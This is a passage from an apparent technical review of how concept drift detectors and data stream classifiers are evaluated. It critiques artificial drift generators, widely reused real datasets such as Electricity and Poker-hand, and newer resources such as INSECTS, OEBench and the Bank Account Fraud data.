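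One objection to artificial drift is that researchers can choose a drift that suits their method. For example, ABCD(X), a version of ABCD that monitors the inputs instead of the errors, had an almost perfect F1 of 0.98 on permuted features but zero on relabelling. It could not detect relabelling because the inputs did not change. A paper that tested it only on permuted features would have missed this failure.

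ABCD(X)'s failure on filtering is more surprising, since filtering removes about half of the later examples and so changes the inputs a great deal. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that detectors without labels do better on changes in the features, but for ABCD(X) this holds only for permutation. ABCD(X) compresses the inputs and measures how well it can reconstruct them. It probably detects permutation because permuted inputs break the patterns it has learned, and misses filtering because the remaining examples resemble earlier ones and can be reconstructed as well as before.

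The relabelling test has a flaw in datasets with two classes. Cerqueira and colleagues call it a label swap, but their published procedure changes every class A label to class B and leaves class B as it is. In Electricity and NOAA, a set of weather records, all examples after an abrupt drift would then have the same label, which is unrealistic for electricity prices. The model would make many errors at first but soon learn to predict that label every time.

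This flaw also affects the test of whether the choice of model matters, which used relabelling on Electricity. Cerqueira and colleagues found that detectors ranked largely the same with five different models, but at least one detector, Page-Hinkley, was a large exception. Its F1 was 0.02 with the Hoeffding tree and 0.78 with OzaBoost, an ensemble whose members concentrate on examples that earlier members got wrong. Its poor results in the main benchmark may therefore be due as much to the Hoeffding tree as to the detector, although Cerqueira and colleagues suspect that the detector has fundamental limitations.

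### The price of shuffling

Shuffling makes the drift point certain, but it also removes the data's time order. In Electricity, for example, it breaks up the runs of equal labels and mixes prices from every season. Errors then arrive almost independently, which is the condition many detectors are designed for. On the original stream, the end of a run can trigger a false alarm. The benchmark's false alarm rates are therefore a poor guide to how many alarms a bank would have to investigate. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses the temporal structure, and leave preserving it to future work.

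One alternative would be to keep the original order and run each detector twice, once on the untouched recording and once on a copy with inserted drift. Both runs would be identical until the insertion, so any later difference in the alarms would be due to the inserted drift. This would measure sensitivity to a known drift under realistic conditions. The evaluator still could not tell which of the other alarms were false, because some might be responses to natural drift.

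### Isolating natural drift

In *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026) try to extract the changes already in a recorded stream instead of inventing them. They first use a drift detector to cut the recording into batches with little drift inside them. The detector does not have to raise alarms in time, so there is no rush to get through the whole recording. They then shuffle each batch to remove any remaining drift, and use statistical tests to check that the batches differ from one another.

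The next step separates real from virtual drift. Hinder and colleagues train a model, such as a random forest, to estimate the probability of each label from the inputs and the batch number. These probabilities serve as each batch's labelling rule, so they can take the inputs from one batch and draw labels for them using another batch's rule. In the bank's case, they could label January's payments using June's rule. Switching from January's rule to June's while keeping the same payments produces purely real drift, while changing the payments under the same rule produces purely virtual drift. Five batches give 25 combinations of inputs and rules, which an evaluator can arrange into a stream with drifts at known times.

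Hinder and colleagues compared streams made in this way with five artificial ones, including SEA and Agrawal. They trained five types of model on 400 examples and tested each on 200 examples without drift, 200 with real drift and 200 with virtual drift. They repeated this 500 times per stream. On the artificial streams, drift nearly always made the models worse, and real drift did more harm than virtual drift. On the streams from recorded data, both effects were much weaker, and virtual drift tended to do slightly more harm than real drift for every model except a linear support vector machine.

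In a second experiment, they added 200 examples from a different concept to the training data to imitate a model that has failed to discard its old data after a drift. When the concepts differed by real drift, the extra examples usually made the models worse on the artificial streams, but they usually made the models better on the three recorded datasets whose natural drift was left unaltered. In those datasets, the old and new rules were similar enough that the benefit of more data outweighed the inconsistency. Tests on SEA or Agrawal may therefore overstate the benefit of forgetting old data.

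The experiment does not prove that natural drift is generally mild. Hinder and colleagues did not match the sizes of the drifts, so the artificial streams may have contained larger ones. In two of the five recorded datasets, the natural real drift was so weak that the researchers replaced it with artificial label changes. Extra data also helps more when there are only 400 training examples than it would for a bank with millions of payments. The method does not recover everything in a recording, either. It depends on the first detector to find the changes and on a model to learn the rules, and shuffling within batches removes short-term dependence here too.

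### Do rankings carry over?

Even if artificial streams exaggerate the effect of drift, they could still show which detector is best. The most direct evidence comes from Cerqueira and colleagues, who also ran the 12 error-monitoring detectors on Agrawal, SEA and STAGGER. The table shows F1 for abrupt drift, and the inserted-drift column averages the four types.

| Detector | Inserted drift | Agrawal | SEA | STAGGER |
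|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| STEPD | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| ABCD | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| HDDMA | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GMA | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

On average across the three generators, SEED, STEPD and ABCD rank first, second and third, as they do on inserted drift. Over all 12 detectors, the two rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With SEA alone, the correlation falls to about 0.68. ABCD, for example, ranks sixth on SEA but first on STAGGER. A ranking from several generators is more likely to carry over to inserted drift than a ranking from one.

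Other conclusions differed between artificial and real data, including which kind of drift is harder to detect. On the real datasets with inserted drift, most detectors scored lower for gradual than for abrupt drift, but on the artificial streams, F1 was higher for gradual drift in 32 of the 36 combinations of detector and generator. This may be because the acceptance window for a gradual drift also includes the transition, so more alarms can count as correct.

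The agreement between the rankings is also only limited evidence about natural drift, because both kinds of stream consist of nearly independent examples with changes that the researchers chose. The ranking by Iovine and colleagues includes the INSECTS streams, whose drift was produced physically, but it pools them with artificial streams, so it does not show whether the same detectors perform best on both.

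*Evaluating Data Distribution Based Concept Drift Detectors* (Kanniainen, 2023), a bachelor's thesis, compared artificial with natural drift. Two detectors that use only the inputs did much worse on four real datasets than on the artificial SEA and Agrawal data. This is weak evidence against the detectors, because Kanniainen had to infer the natural drifts from falls in a classifier's accuracy. In the Airlines dataset, this method marked every batch but one as drifting. A fall in accuracy can also come from real drift that leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, which neither detector could have found.

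One of the detectors had a perfect score on SEA, although the distribution of inputs never changes in a standard SEA stream. The drift in the versions tested must therefore have altered the inputs as well, perhaps because the generator kept the two classes equally common while the threshold moved. Two experiments on SEA may thus test different kinds of drift, and a reader can compare them only if both papers report their exact settings.

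Researchers can measure detection delays and missed drifts only when the drift is known. Artificial streams therefore suit questions about how detectors work, such as how a detector's delay depends on the size of a jump in the error rate. This does not justify relying on SEA, since inserted and isolated drifts also have known positions. A bank also cannot use artificial streams to learn how often its fraud patterns change, by how much, or whether its inputs change at the same time. It can learn those facts only from recorded data, and it needs them to decide which artificial drifts are worth testing.

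## What is wrong with the real datasets in common use?

Researchers have few recordings of real streams. Souza and colleagues reviewed more than 150 papers from leading conferences and journals, covering about two decades, and found that the papers relied on roughly 15 real datasets. Researchers in ordinary classification could choose from more than 300 in one public archive, the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The shortage was already known. Minku (2018) had sent a message titled *Real world datasets for concept drift studies* to a mailing list on concept drift, asking colleagues for additions to Wikipedia's list of real datasets "believed to contain concept drifts".

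Souza and colleagues describe 16 popular datasets, many of which are still in use. The table below shows how often they appear in six studies from 2025 and 2026, three of which this report has not yet introduced. *Online-BLS* (2025) presents a fast classifier for streams, and *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) presents a new kind of decision tree. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for deciding whether to retrain a model, alert its operators or restore an earlier version.

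| Study | Real datasets | Among the 16 | Electricity | Forest Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Online-BLS* (streams with drift only) | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Khan and Sadaoui | 2 | 1 | yes | no |
| *When Does Oversampling Help?* | 6 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Sadeghian and colleagues | 8 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Gower-Winter and colleagues | 11 | 7 | yes | yes |
| *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* | 24 | 11 | yes | yes |

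All six studies use Electricity, and five use Forest Covertype. Of the 24 entries from outside the old list, ten are streams from the INSECTS collection. Six studies are too few to estimate shares for the whole field, and they were not chosen at random.

The next table describes 12 of the 16 datasets. None of them comes with a record of when its concept changed, so the last column gives only the causes of drift that researchers have suggested.

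| Dataset | Task | Source | Examples | Order | Suggested cause of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | price up or down | New South Wales electricity market | 45,312 | time | seasons, market expansion |
| Forest Covertype | type of forest on a plot | US Forest Service | 581,012 | location, route unknown | change of location |
| Poker-hand | value of a five-card hand | simulated deals | 1,025,010 | none in the original | none |
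| Airlines | flight delayed or not | US flight records | 539,383 | time | none given |
| KDDCUP99 | kind of network attack | nine weeks of network traffic | 494,021 | time, no timestamps | changing traffic |
| Gas Sensor Array | which of six gases | laboratory in San Diego | 13,910 | unexplained | gas concentration |
| Sensor Stream | which of 54 sensors | Intel laboratory in Berkeley | 2,219,803 | time | none given |
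| Powersupply | hour of the day | Italian electricity company | 29,928 | time | season, weather, weekends |
| NOAA Weather | rain or no rain | weather records from Nebraska | 18,159 | time | slow change over 50 years |
| Rialto | which of ten buildings | webcam in Venice | 82,250 | time | weather and light |
| Ozone | high-ozone day or not | air measurements around Houston | 2,534 | time | none given |
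| Luxembourg | high or low internet use | European Social Survey | 1,901 | time | changing internet use |

### Drift that nobody has documented

Researchers disagree about the drift even in Electricity, probably the most popular of these datasets. Sadeghian and colleagues list its drift as gradual. Prati and de Faria describe seasonal drift and one abrupt change, caused by an expansion of the market. De Almeida and colleagues cite an analysis that found mostly virtual drift. All three descriptions could be correct, since a stream can contain several kinds of drift. But a researcher who wants to test a detector for abrupt real drift needs to know whether and when such drift occurs in Electricity.

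The usual reason for expecting Forest Covertype to drift over time is doubtful. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) follows the convention that such datasets drift because they are in time order and describe changing phenomena, in this case the composition of forests. The paper states that it assumes this drift and does not claim to have established it. According to Prati and de Faria, however, the file is ordered geographically, with neighbouring examples coming from neighbouring places, so a change along the stream shows how forests differ from place to place. Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026), in *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, list the drift in Forest Covertype, Airlines, Rialto and Poker-hand as unknown.

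Researchers often take a fall in accuracy as evidence of drift. Souza and colleagues object that a model can also lose accuracy because it generalises poorly or because a stretch of the data is noisy. De Almeida and colleagues tried to narrow down the explanation by comparing a fixed model, trained on the first 10% of each stream, with a Hoeffding tree that kept learning but could not discard old examples. The fixed model lost much accuracy on most of the real datasets they tested. The Hoeffding tree avoided most of these losses on Electricity, Forest Covertype, Poker-hand and the parking dataset PKLot.

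The tree still counted the old examples, so it should have performed poorly if they had contradicted the new ones. De Almeida and colleagues conclude that the drift in these four datasets may be mainly virtual. Any drift in Poker-hand must be virtual, because the five cards determine the value of a hand and the rules of poker never change. For Airlines, they found that random restarts improved neither a Hoeffding tree nor naive Bayes at any restart rate. This is weak evidence against strong real drift in Airlines, because a restart discards useful examples along with outdated ones.

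Analysts cannot simply reconstruct the missing record of drift from the data. Gower-Winter and colleagues illustrate this with a variable whose mean rises steadily from 0 to about 10. An analyst who splits the recording in half compares averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, and measures a change of about 5. Comparing short stretches at either end would give a figure closer to 10, but from far fewer examples. Any estimate of the drift's size or date therefore depends partly on which stretches the analyst compares.

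Souza and colleagues propose a test of whether a model needs to forget. The researcher trains one classifier for each concept and another on all the concepts together. If the separate classifiers are more accurate on average, the concepts contradict one another and forgetting should help. But the test requires knowing where each concept begins and ends.

### An order that nobody has explained

The order of a stream's examples determines its drift, so an arbitrary order produces arbitrary drift. The clearest case is Poker-hand, whose original version contains no drift. MOA's version resembles a stream only because its hands were reordered, which raises the no-change baseline's accuracy from 43% to 75%. Souza and colleagues do not object to reordering a dataset to make a benchmark, as long as the reordering is explained.

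It is not always clear which version a paper used. De Almeida and colleagues probably used the reordered one. They give the size of the original dataset, 1,025,010 hands, but measured a dependence of 0.38 between neighbouring labels, which independent hands would not show. Assis and colleagues used a version with only 829,201 hands. Someone may have deleted the repeats, since a million random deals contain about 830,000 different hands if the order of the cards within a hand does not matter. Deleting them could also explain the order of the data, because software often finds repeats by sorting, which places similar hands side by side, but this is only a guess.

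*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, lists Poker-hand among the real datasets that contain drift and calls its drift "categorical". A reader relying on this description could mistake a detector's alarms on the reordered hands for signs of a real-world change.

The order of examples in Forest Covertype is only partly meaningful. Each example describes a plot of 30 by 30 metres, but the dataset does not include the plots' coordinates. If the examples cover a rectangular forest row by row, always from west to east, the stream jumps from the eastern edge to the western edge at the end of every row, which can look like abrupt, recurring drift. If the rows alternate in direction, there are no such jumps. Souza and colleagues also question whether a single sequence of examples can sensibly represent a two-dimensional area.

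Gas Sensor Array was not originally a stream either. Between January 2007 and February 2011, experimenters in San Diego released one of six gases at a chosen concentration into a test chamber and recorded the response of 16 chemical sensors. The measurements were independent of each other, and the dataset groups them into batches that, according to Souza and colleagues, do not follow a common order. The sensors may well have aged over those four years, so the data could contain slow natural drift. But a sudden change between neighbouring examples may only mean that the experimenters had changed the concentration.

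Some tasks are also artificial. In Powersupply, the model has to infer the hour of the day from the amount of electricity supplied, although the hour is already known. In Sensor Stream, it has to identify which sensor sent a reading, which the operator of a sensor network would normally know. High accuracy on such a task has little practical value, and it is hard to say what consequences a wrong prediction would have.

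### Short streams with steady classes

Of the 16 datasets that Souza and colleagues describe, only Poker-hand and Sensor Stream have more than a million examples, and ten have fewer than 50,000. Even Poker-hand takes up only about 20 megabytes. An ordinary computer can hold all of these examples in memory, so the datasets do not test whether a method can work within the memory limits that are supposed to distinguish stream learning.

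Short streams also leave little time for drift and recovery. Chess.com, a record of one player's online games, has 534 examples. In the earlier calculation, DDM needed about 105 examples, a fifth of that dataset, to detect a jump in the error rate from 10% to 30%. An evaluator could therefore observe very few such changes from start to finish.

Short datasets are a bigger problem when an experiment includes the steps a company would take before replacing a model. In the system of Sadeghian and colleagues, a new model takes over only after delayed labels arrive and it passes a trial on part of the traffic. With their default settings, the full cycle takes about 6,390 examples from the onset of a drift. Electricity is long enough for seven cycles and NOAA Weather for fewer than three. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore excluded streams with fewer than about 15,000 examples, which would rule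 out seven of the 16 popular datasets.

Class proportions also hardly change in Electricity or NOAA Weather. Souza and colleagues counted the labels in successive blocks of 1,000 examples and found little change in both datasets. In NOAA Weather, about 31% of days are rainy, and this share stays almost constant over the 50 years. Neither dataset can be used to test how well a method would perform if fraud rose from 1% to 10% of payments, as in the bank example. They are also poor substitutes for fraud data because neither has a rare class.

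Researchers have created rare classes from the old data. To evaluate a method called Learn++.NIE, they removed examples of one class from Electricity, which Souza and colleagues consider a change to the real problem. *When Does Oversampling Help?* turned the seven classes of Forest Covertype into two, the rarer of which makes up about 3% of the data. It also used a dataset of 284,807 credit card payments, of which about 0.17% are fraudulent. This rate is closer to what a bank faces, but it means the dataset contains fewer than 500 frauds. If these were spread over several concepts, a model would have few examples of fraud to learn from in each.

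### How the choice of datasets can decide the result

Many papers use only one to three real streams alongside a larger number of artificial ones. Souza and colleagues showed how much the results then depend on which datasets are chosen. They ran naive Bayes with DDM and with CUSUM, and grouped the results by dataset into three sets of three.

| Datasets | Result |
|---|---|
| Forest Covertype, Gas Sensor Array, Ozone | DDM is better |
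| NOAA Weather, KDDCUP99, Luxembourg | the two are about equal |
| Sensor Stream, Airlines, Poker-hand | CUSUM is better |

Souza and colleagues chose these sets to make their point, so the table does not show how often an honest selection would mislead. For a rough idea, suppose a new method beats an old one on eight of the 16 datasets and loses on the other eight. There are 560 ways to choose three datasets from 16, and in 56 of them the new method wins all three times. A researcher who picked three at random would therefore have a 10% chance of seeing the new method win every time, although the methods are evenly matched. One who tried all 16 and reported only the best three could always report three wins.

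Statistical tests cannot make up for so few datasets. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice, uses the direction and relative size of the difference on each dataset. *When Does Oversampling Help?* points out that this test needs at least six datasets to give a significant result at the 5% level, and that the smallest possible two-sided p-value with six is 0.031. With three datasets, it is 0.25, however large the differences are. The test also assumes that the datasets are independent of one another and represent the streams on which people will use the method. The few datasets in common use hardly meet the second condition.

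A similar bias can arise when a whole field reuses the same datasets, even if no individual researcher selects datasets unfairly. If researchers keep developing methods that do well on Electricity and abandon the rest, published methods will gradually become better suited to Electricity than to streams in general. This is an inference, and the bias would matter more in a field with 15 datasets than in one with 300.

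### Why realistic datasets are scarce

*Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) describes a "fundamental shortage" of suitable datasets. One reason it gives is that people often cannot obtain the ground truth about drift in a real process.

Commercial secrecy is probably one reason realistic datasets are scarce. A bank has good reasons not to publish its payment records, which contain private information about customers and could help fraudsters learn what the bank overlooks. This is an inference, but the origins of the public datasets fit it. Many come from government agencies, laboratories and surveys, and KDDCUP99 and Airlines come from data competitions. Exceptions include PAKDD, a dataset of credit card customers from a Brazilian retail chain. Licences can cause difficulties even with public data. Sadeghian and colleagues obtained NOAA Weather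 from a repository whose licence does not cover that dataset, and they did not redistribute any of the data they used.

True labels are also hard to get. Žliobaitė and colleagues note that they can be too costly or even impossible to obtain, and that a lender typically waits a year to learn whether a borrower went bankrupt. If an expert needs one minute per example, labelling a million examples takes more than 16,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. The expert would also have to apply the same standards throughout, because a change in standards would look like real drift.

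The cost of labels may help explain why so many popular datasets consist of routine measurements. In Electricity, NOAA Weather, Ozone, Powersupply and Sensor Stream, the label comes from the recording itself, so nobody has to pay an expert. Souza and colleagues classify all five as sequences in which each observation develops from earlier ones, and consider such data the most affected by temporal dependence. Researchers who look for cheap labels will therefore often end up with streams on which repeating the previous label works well as a prediction.

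Forest Covertype, KDDCUP99 and Keystroke have labels but no timestamps or locations. Keystroke comes from typing sessions on different days, and its users became faster with practice. Without timestamps, a researcher cannot easily tell whether a change in typing rhythm happened during a session or between two sessions. Researchers also cannot use dates to match a change in KDDCUP99 to an event on the network.

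A company's decisions can also distort its records. Žliobaitė and colleagues warn that an adaptive system's adaptations bias the data it collects. In the fraud example, suppose 10% of payments are fraudulent and the bank begins to block the 950 in every 10,000 that match the suspicious pattern. The remaining 9,050 contain 500 frauds, so if the bank never learns which blocked payments were fraudulent, its recorded fraud rate falls to 5.5%. The labelled payments would show a large drift on the day the bank changed its rule, although neither customers nor fraudsters had changed. To publish a useful dataset, the bank would have to include a history of its models and decisions.

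A record of what caused each change is the hardest information to add after a dataset has been collected. The date on which an electricity market expanded can be documented because someone had to announce it, but no one announces a new form of fraud or records when a spam filter's user loses interest in a topic. Even a known date for the cause would not establish when the data changed, since people may respond to a new rule weeks later or prepare for it in advance. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by controlling the conditions during collection, but then they are choosing the changes themselves.

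### What the old datasets are still good for

The main argument for keeping the old datasets is that new results can be compared with earlier ones. *When Does Oversampling Help?* includes Electricity, KDDCUP99 and PAKDD because the paper that introduced one of its oversampling methods had used them. That earlier paper assumed that labels arrive immediately, so the shared datasets allow a direct comparison with results for late labels. If the three datasets had been new, any difference in results might have come from the data.

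This argument holds only if studies use the same examples in the same order, which they do not always do. On Forest Covertype, Souza and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.07% for the no-change baseline, while Gower-Winter and colleagues report 91.4%. The baseline has no settings and no randomness, so the two studies must have scored different examples or ordered them differently. The gap of almost four points is larger than many of the differences between methods that such studies report. If a paper gives the baseline's accuracy, readers can at least notice the mismatch.

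Old datasets are also useful as a minimum check that a method runs on real data. Forest Covertype has 54 features and seven classes, and a spam email collection has 97,851 features, whereas the generated SEA data has three features and two classes. A method that crashes, runs out of memory or never predicts a rare class on such real data is not ready for use. Passing the check does not show that the method adapts to drift, but a paper can report the result without claiming that it does.

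A dataset without drift can serve as a negative control, a test in which nothing should happen. Sadeghian and colleagues used the original Poker-hand dataset this way. Its concept never changes, so their system should never need to restore an earlier model. On this stream of more than a million examples, some of the strategies they compared differed in net benefit by less than the value of one correct prediction. The original Poker-hand could also be used to test drift detectors, since every alarm on it is false. For this purpose, the hands have to stay in their original order.

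## How realistic are the newer datasets?

The defects of the older datasets suggest five tests for a newer one:

- Natural order: the examples come in the order in which they occurred, with timestamps.
- Known cause: someone recorded what changed and when, without inferring it from a model's errors.
- Enough length: the stream contains several changes, and a model has time to recover between them.
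- Realistic labels: the labels answer a question that a user would ask, and the dataset shows when each label would arrive, if at all.
- Public access: other researchers can obtain the same examples and repeat the experiment.

The protocol matters too, since some evaluators test a model frozen at a certain date and others let it keep learning.

### Mosquitoes in a heated chamber

The INSECTS streams best meet the requirement that the cause of drift is known. Souza and colleagues collected the data for a trap that catches disease-carrying mosquitoes and lets other insects go, so it must identify each insect as it enters. An infrared lamp shines between two parallel mirrors onto a light sensor. A passing insect's wings and body block part of the light, and the sensor records the flicker as a sound-like signal lasting a few tenths of a second. The most useful feature is wingbeat frequency, which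 was 402 beats per second for one female *Aedes aegypti*, the yellow fever mosquito. The published data contain 33 features of this kind.

Temperature affects an insect's metabolism and therefore its wing beats. For about three months, Souza and colleagues kept insects in chambers in São Carlos, Brazil, and varied the temperature from 20 to 40°C and the humidity from 20% to 90%. They found no clear effect of humidity. Each container held a single species, so they knew which species produced each signal. They obtained about a million recordings of 17 species and separated seven of the species by sex, for a total of 24 classes.

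Each of the 11 streams follows a chosen sequence of temperatures. At each step, recordings were drawn at random from those made at that temperature, rounded to a whole degree, so the published recordings are not in their original order. The temperature was then removed from the data.

| Pattern | Temperature during the stream | Examples, balanced | Examples, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | rises from 20 to 40°C | 57,018 | 452,044 |
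| Abrupt | jumps five times, first from 30 to 20°C | 52,848 | 355,275 |
| Incremental and gradual | falls from 37 to 35°C, alternates between 35 and 23°C, then rises from 23 to 27°C | 24,150 | 143,323 |
| Incremental, abrupt and recurring | rises from 20 to 40°C three times, with a sudden drop between rises | 79,986 | 452,044 |
| Incremental and recurring | rises from 20 to 40°C, falls back and rises again | 79,986 | 452,044 |
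| Out of control | random | none | 905,145 |

All but the last pattern use six classes, the males and females of three mosquito species. "Balanced" means these classes are about equally common over the whole stream. Souza and colleagues also varied the class proportions over time to imitate influences such as the insects' daily rhythm.

The sensor, the insects and the effect of temperature are all real. Temperature alters the insects' flight naturally, whereas a researcher chooses how the concept changes in a generator such as SEA. A model can also become more accurate by forgetting old concepts in this data. Souza and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each of six temperatures, using females of two species. These forests were 90% accurate on average, compared with 84% for a single forest trained on all six temperatures. At 24°C the difference was 20 percentage points.

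The order of the examples is artificial. Souza and colleagues accept that some might call the data "semi-real", but argue that all the changes could happen to a trap in use. Each change could happen, but the researchers chose how often the temperature changes and by how much, so the streams cannot be used to estimate how often a real trap would need to adapt. Drawing recordings at random also removed every other source of drift in the features, such as a sensor that slowly gets dirty. Without timestamps, nobody can test whether a model finishes updating before the next insect arrives.

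Hiding the temperature makes the drift harder to handle than necessary. The containers had thermometers, and a trap could have one too. If the model received the temperature as an input, much of the drift would become virtual. The labels are also better than those a user would have. In the field, an expert would have to identify the captured insects, perhaps days later, and nobody would check the ones the trap let go.

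Stream length depends on the version. In the balanced abrupt stream, the last two changes are only 828 examples apart, so with an acceptance window of 1,000 examples, a single alarm could count as detecting either change. In the imbalanced version, all the gaps between changes are longer than 25,000 examples.

Temporal dependence is much weaker than in the Electricity dataset. Across the 11 streams, the no-change baseline scores between 13% and 42%, and an adaptive random forest scores between 64% and 80%. The 42% comes from a balanced stream, where independent labels from six equally common classes would match the previous label only 17% of the time. Some dependence therefore remains, probably because class proportions vary from one stretch to the next.

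The published order of the out-of-control stream may not be fully random. Souza and colleagues describe it as random, which would make the stream free of drift and a good negative control, but they also list its changes as occurring throughout the stream and describe classes that emerge over time. Chance could explain the new classes, because the rarest has 17 examples, and in a random order the first of these would appear after about 50,000 others on average. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the alarms that ADWIN raised while monitoring naive Bayes. There were 237, or one every 3,800 examples, whereas in the simulation by Bifet and colleagues ADWIN raised a false alarm only once in five million. Restarting the classifier after these alarms also raised its accuracy from 46.0% to 49.9%. Shuffling the examples again would give a stream without drift.

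### The USP repository

Souza and colleagues published the 11 streams in the USP Data Stream Repository, together with the 16 older datasets they had reviewed. For each of the 27 datasets, the repository gives the results of two simple baselines, no-change and majority class. Researchers can use these results to check their own copy of a dataset.

The repository has made data easier to obtain, but its 27 datasets add less variety than 27 unrelated datasets would, because eleven of them come from one sensor and one collection of recordings. Three of the imbalanced streams have exactly 452,044 examples each, and the majority-class baseline has the same accuracy on all three, 29.76%, so they are probably the same recordings in three different orders. A method that performs best on all three has shown that it can handle different temperature patterns, but a statistical test should not count them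 as three independent datasets.

### Fifty-five recorded streams

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach in *OEBench* and looked for existing recordings with a natural order. They searched the UCI repository, the data-sharing site Kaggle and the USP repository for streams of table rows. Each stream had to have more than 5,000 examples, at least five features and a meaningful task, which ruled out Poker-hand. They kept 55 streams, including records of air quality, energy use, sales and fraud. The collection is more varied than the older datasets, but more than half of its streams (30) are still short, with at most 50,000 examples each.

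None of the streams came with a record of its drifts, so Diao and colleagues estimated them. They cut each stream into windows and applied five drift detectors to the inputs, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, and four to a simple model's errors, including DDM and ADWIN. They also used two other algorithms to look for outliers and counted the missing values. In 80% of the streams, the detectors found drift between neighbouring windows more than 10% of the time. In 90%, more than 2% of the examples appeared to be outliers, and in 40%, more than 5% of the rows had missing values.

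The figures for drift are hard to interpret. Diao and colleagues checked their method on generated streams of 100 windows. The average drift score was 0.289 for streams with three changes in the inputs and 0.356 for streams with 15. The score ranked the streams correctly, but five times as many changes raised it by less than a quarter. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also assumes independent examples. In Room Occupancy, one of the 55 datasets, a window lasts two hours. A room that warms up during the morning will have different temperatures in successive windows, so the test will signal drift every day even if the relation between the readings and the number of people never changes.

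Part of the measured drift may arise because Diao and colleagues sorted each stream by time and then removed the time-related features. An electricity company knows the month, and a model with that information might need much less adaptation. Removing a variable that a user would have can turn a predictable pattern into drift, as with the hidden temperature in INSECTS.

Fifty-five streams were too many for the main experiments, so Diao and colleagues selected five. They described each stream by its size, task, missing values, outliers and two kinds of drift. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the streams into five groups and took the stream nearest the centre of each.

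| Selected stream | Examples | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Room Occupancy | 10,129 | 2 hours |
| Electricity | 45,312 | 2 weeks |
| INSECTS, incremental and recurring, balanced | 79,986 | 100 examples |
| Air quality in Shunyi, Beijing | 35,064 | 30 days |
| Power consumption in Tetouan, Morocco | 52,417 | 15 days |

The clustering thus led back to Electricity. Three other clustering algorithms produced mostly the same selection, so Electricity may be typical of the available streams, but this does not show that it is typical of the streams that companies keep private.

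The protocol is more realistic than the usual one in that the model predicts a whole window before it learns any of that window's labels. On Electricity, it may wait up to two weeks for a label. The best of ten methods, an adaptive random forest, had an error rate of 25%. Gower-Winter and colleagues measured an error rate of about 12% for the same kind of model with immediate labels. The delay probably explains much of the gap, though the software and settings also differed.

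Diao and colleagues also found that more training data did not reliably make models more accurate. For another air quality station in Beijing, they trained one decision tree on the first 11 windows and another on only the latest five, then tested both on the twelfth. The tree trained on less data had a loss of 0.299, compared with 0.347 for the other. This single test came at the end of the first year, before any season had returned, so it doesn't show whether one winter's readings would help a model predict the next winter's. In the experiment by Hinder and colleagues, older data usually did help on recorded streams.

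Recorded data can also contain outliers that generators usually leave out. In another set of Beijing air measurements, one precipitation reading was 999,990, although normal values lie between 0 and 100. It made a neural network's loss very large or even infinite in later windows and tripled a decision tree's loss. Removing apparent outliers improved the results on the Shunyi data but not on Room Occupancy, perhaps because some unusual readings were correct.

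### Bank records from a generator

A bank that wants to test its fraud model would prefer data from another bank. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, released the nearest public equivalent, Bank Account Fraud (BAF). It consists of six datasets, each with a million applications to open an account online. The applications are based on eight months of records from a large bank, but none of them is real. Jesus and colleagues produced them in five steps:

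1. They reduced the records to 30 features, chosen mainly for their importance to fraud models.
2. They added random noise to each column and grouped ages and incomes into bands, so that nobody could easily recognise an applicant.
3. They trained CTGAN, a neural network that learns to generate realistic table rows, on the noisy records. The month of the application was one of the columns.
4. They generated 2.5 million applications and kept a million, so that each month had about the original share of applications and of fraud.
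5. They made sure that no generated application was identical to an original one.

BAF is large, and fraud in it is realistically rare, making up between 0.85% and 1.5% of applications depending on the month. The base dataset contains about 11,000 frauds, or about 1.1% of all applications, while the older credit card dataset contains fewer than 500.

The main drawback is the loss of detail about timing. The data give only the month of each application, and an average month has 125,000 applications in no meaningful order. If fraudsters had attacked the bank for four days in June, the generated data would spread their applications over the whole month. A stream made from BAF can therefore show at most seven changes, all at the turn of a month. An evaluator cannot use it to measure how many hours or days a detector takes to detect a change.

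The generator also produces each row separately. Some features summarise other applications, such as the number from the same postcode, but nothing ensures that the dataset contains that many. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) treats the loss of such links between rows as a general problem. Fraud detection relies on patterns across records, such as bursts of activity or infrastructure shared by several accounts. The usual checks on generated data compare the columns' distributions and correlations with the real ones, and test whether a classifier trained on generated rows works on real rows. Data can pass both checks without reproducing the bursts. In the paper's benchmark, a rule for suspicious behaviour was triggered less often by CTGAN's data than by real fraud, so a threshold tuned on the generated data would be too permissive in use. Jesus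 and colleagues relied on the same two kinds of check for BAF.

The labels are incomplete because the bank learned whether an application was fraudulent only if it accepted the applicant. Jesus and colleagues describe the bank's screening as minimal, limited to legal requirements and basic conditions such as age and residence, so the resulting bias is probably smaller than in data from a bank that already blocks suspected fraud. The data do not show how long each label took to arrive.

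Two of the six datasets contain drift that Jesus and colleagues inserted after the sixth month. In Variant IV, the fraud rates of older and younger applicants differ at first and then become equal. In Variant V, two additional features help identify fraud in one age group for six months and then stop helping, as if fraudsters had learned to avoid detection. Jesus and colleagues trained 100 models on the first six months, froze them and tested them on the last two months. The models did worse on these variants than on similar ones without the change, and the models that did best on the base dataset did not always do best on these variants.

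A researcher who uses BAF to test drift detection therefore has to choose the variant carefully. Minato and colleagues used the base dataset and Variants I and II, which contain no inserted change over time, so it is not surprising that the error rate hardly changed. Variant V would have been a better choice, although its drift is artificial, like all inserted drift.

### Dated portraits, headlines and hospital records

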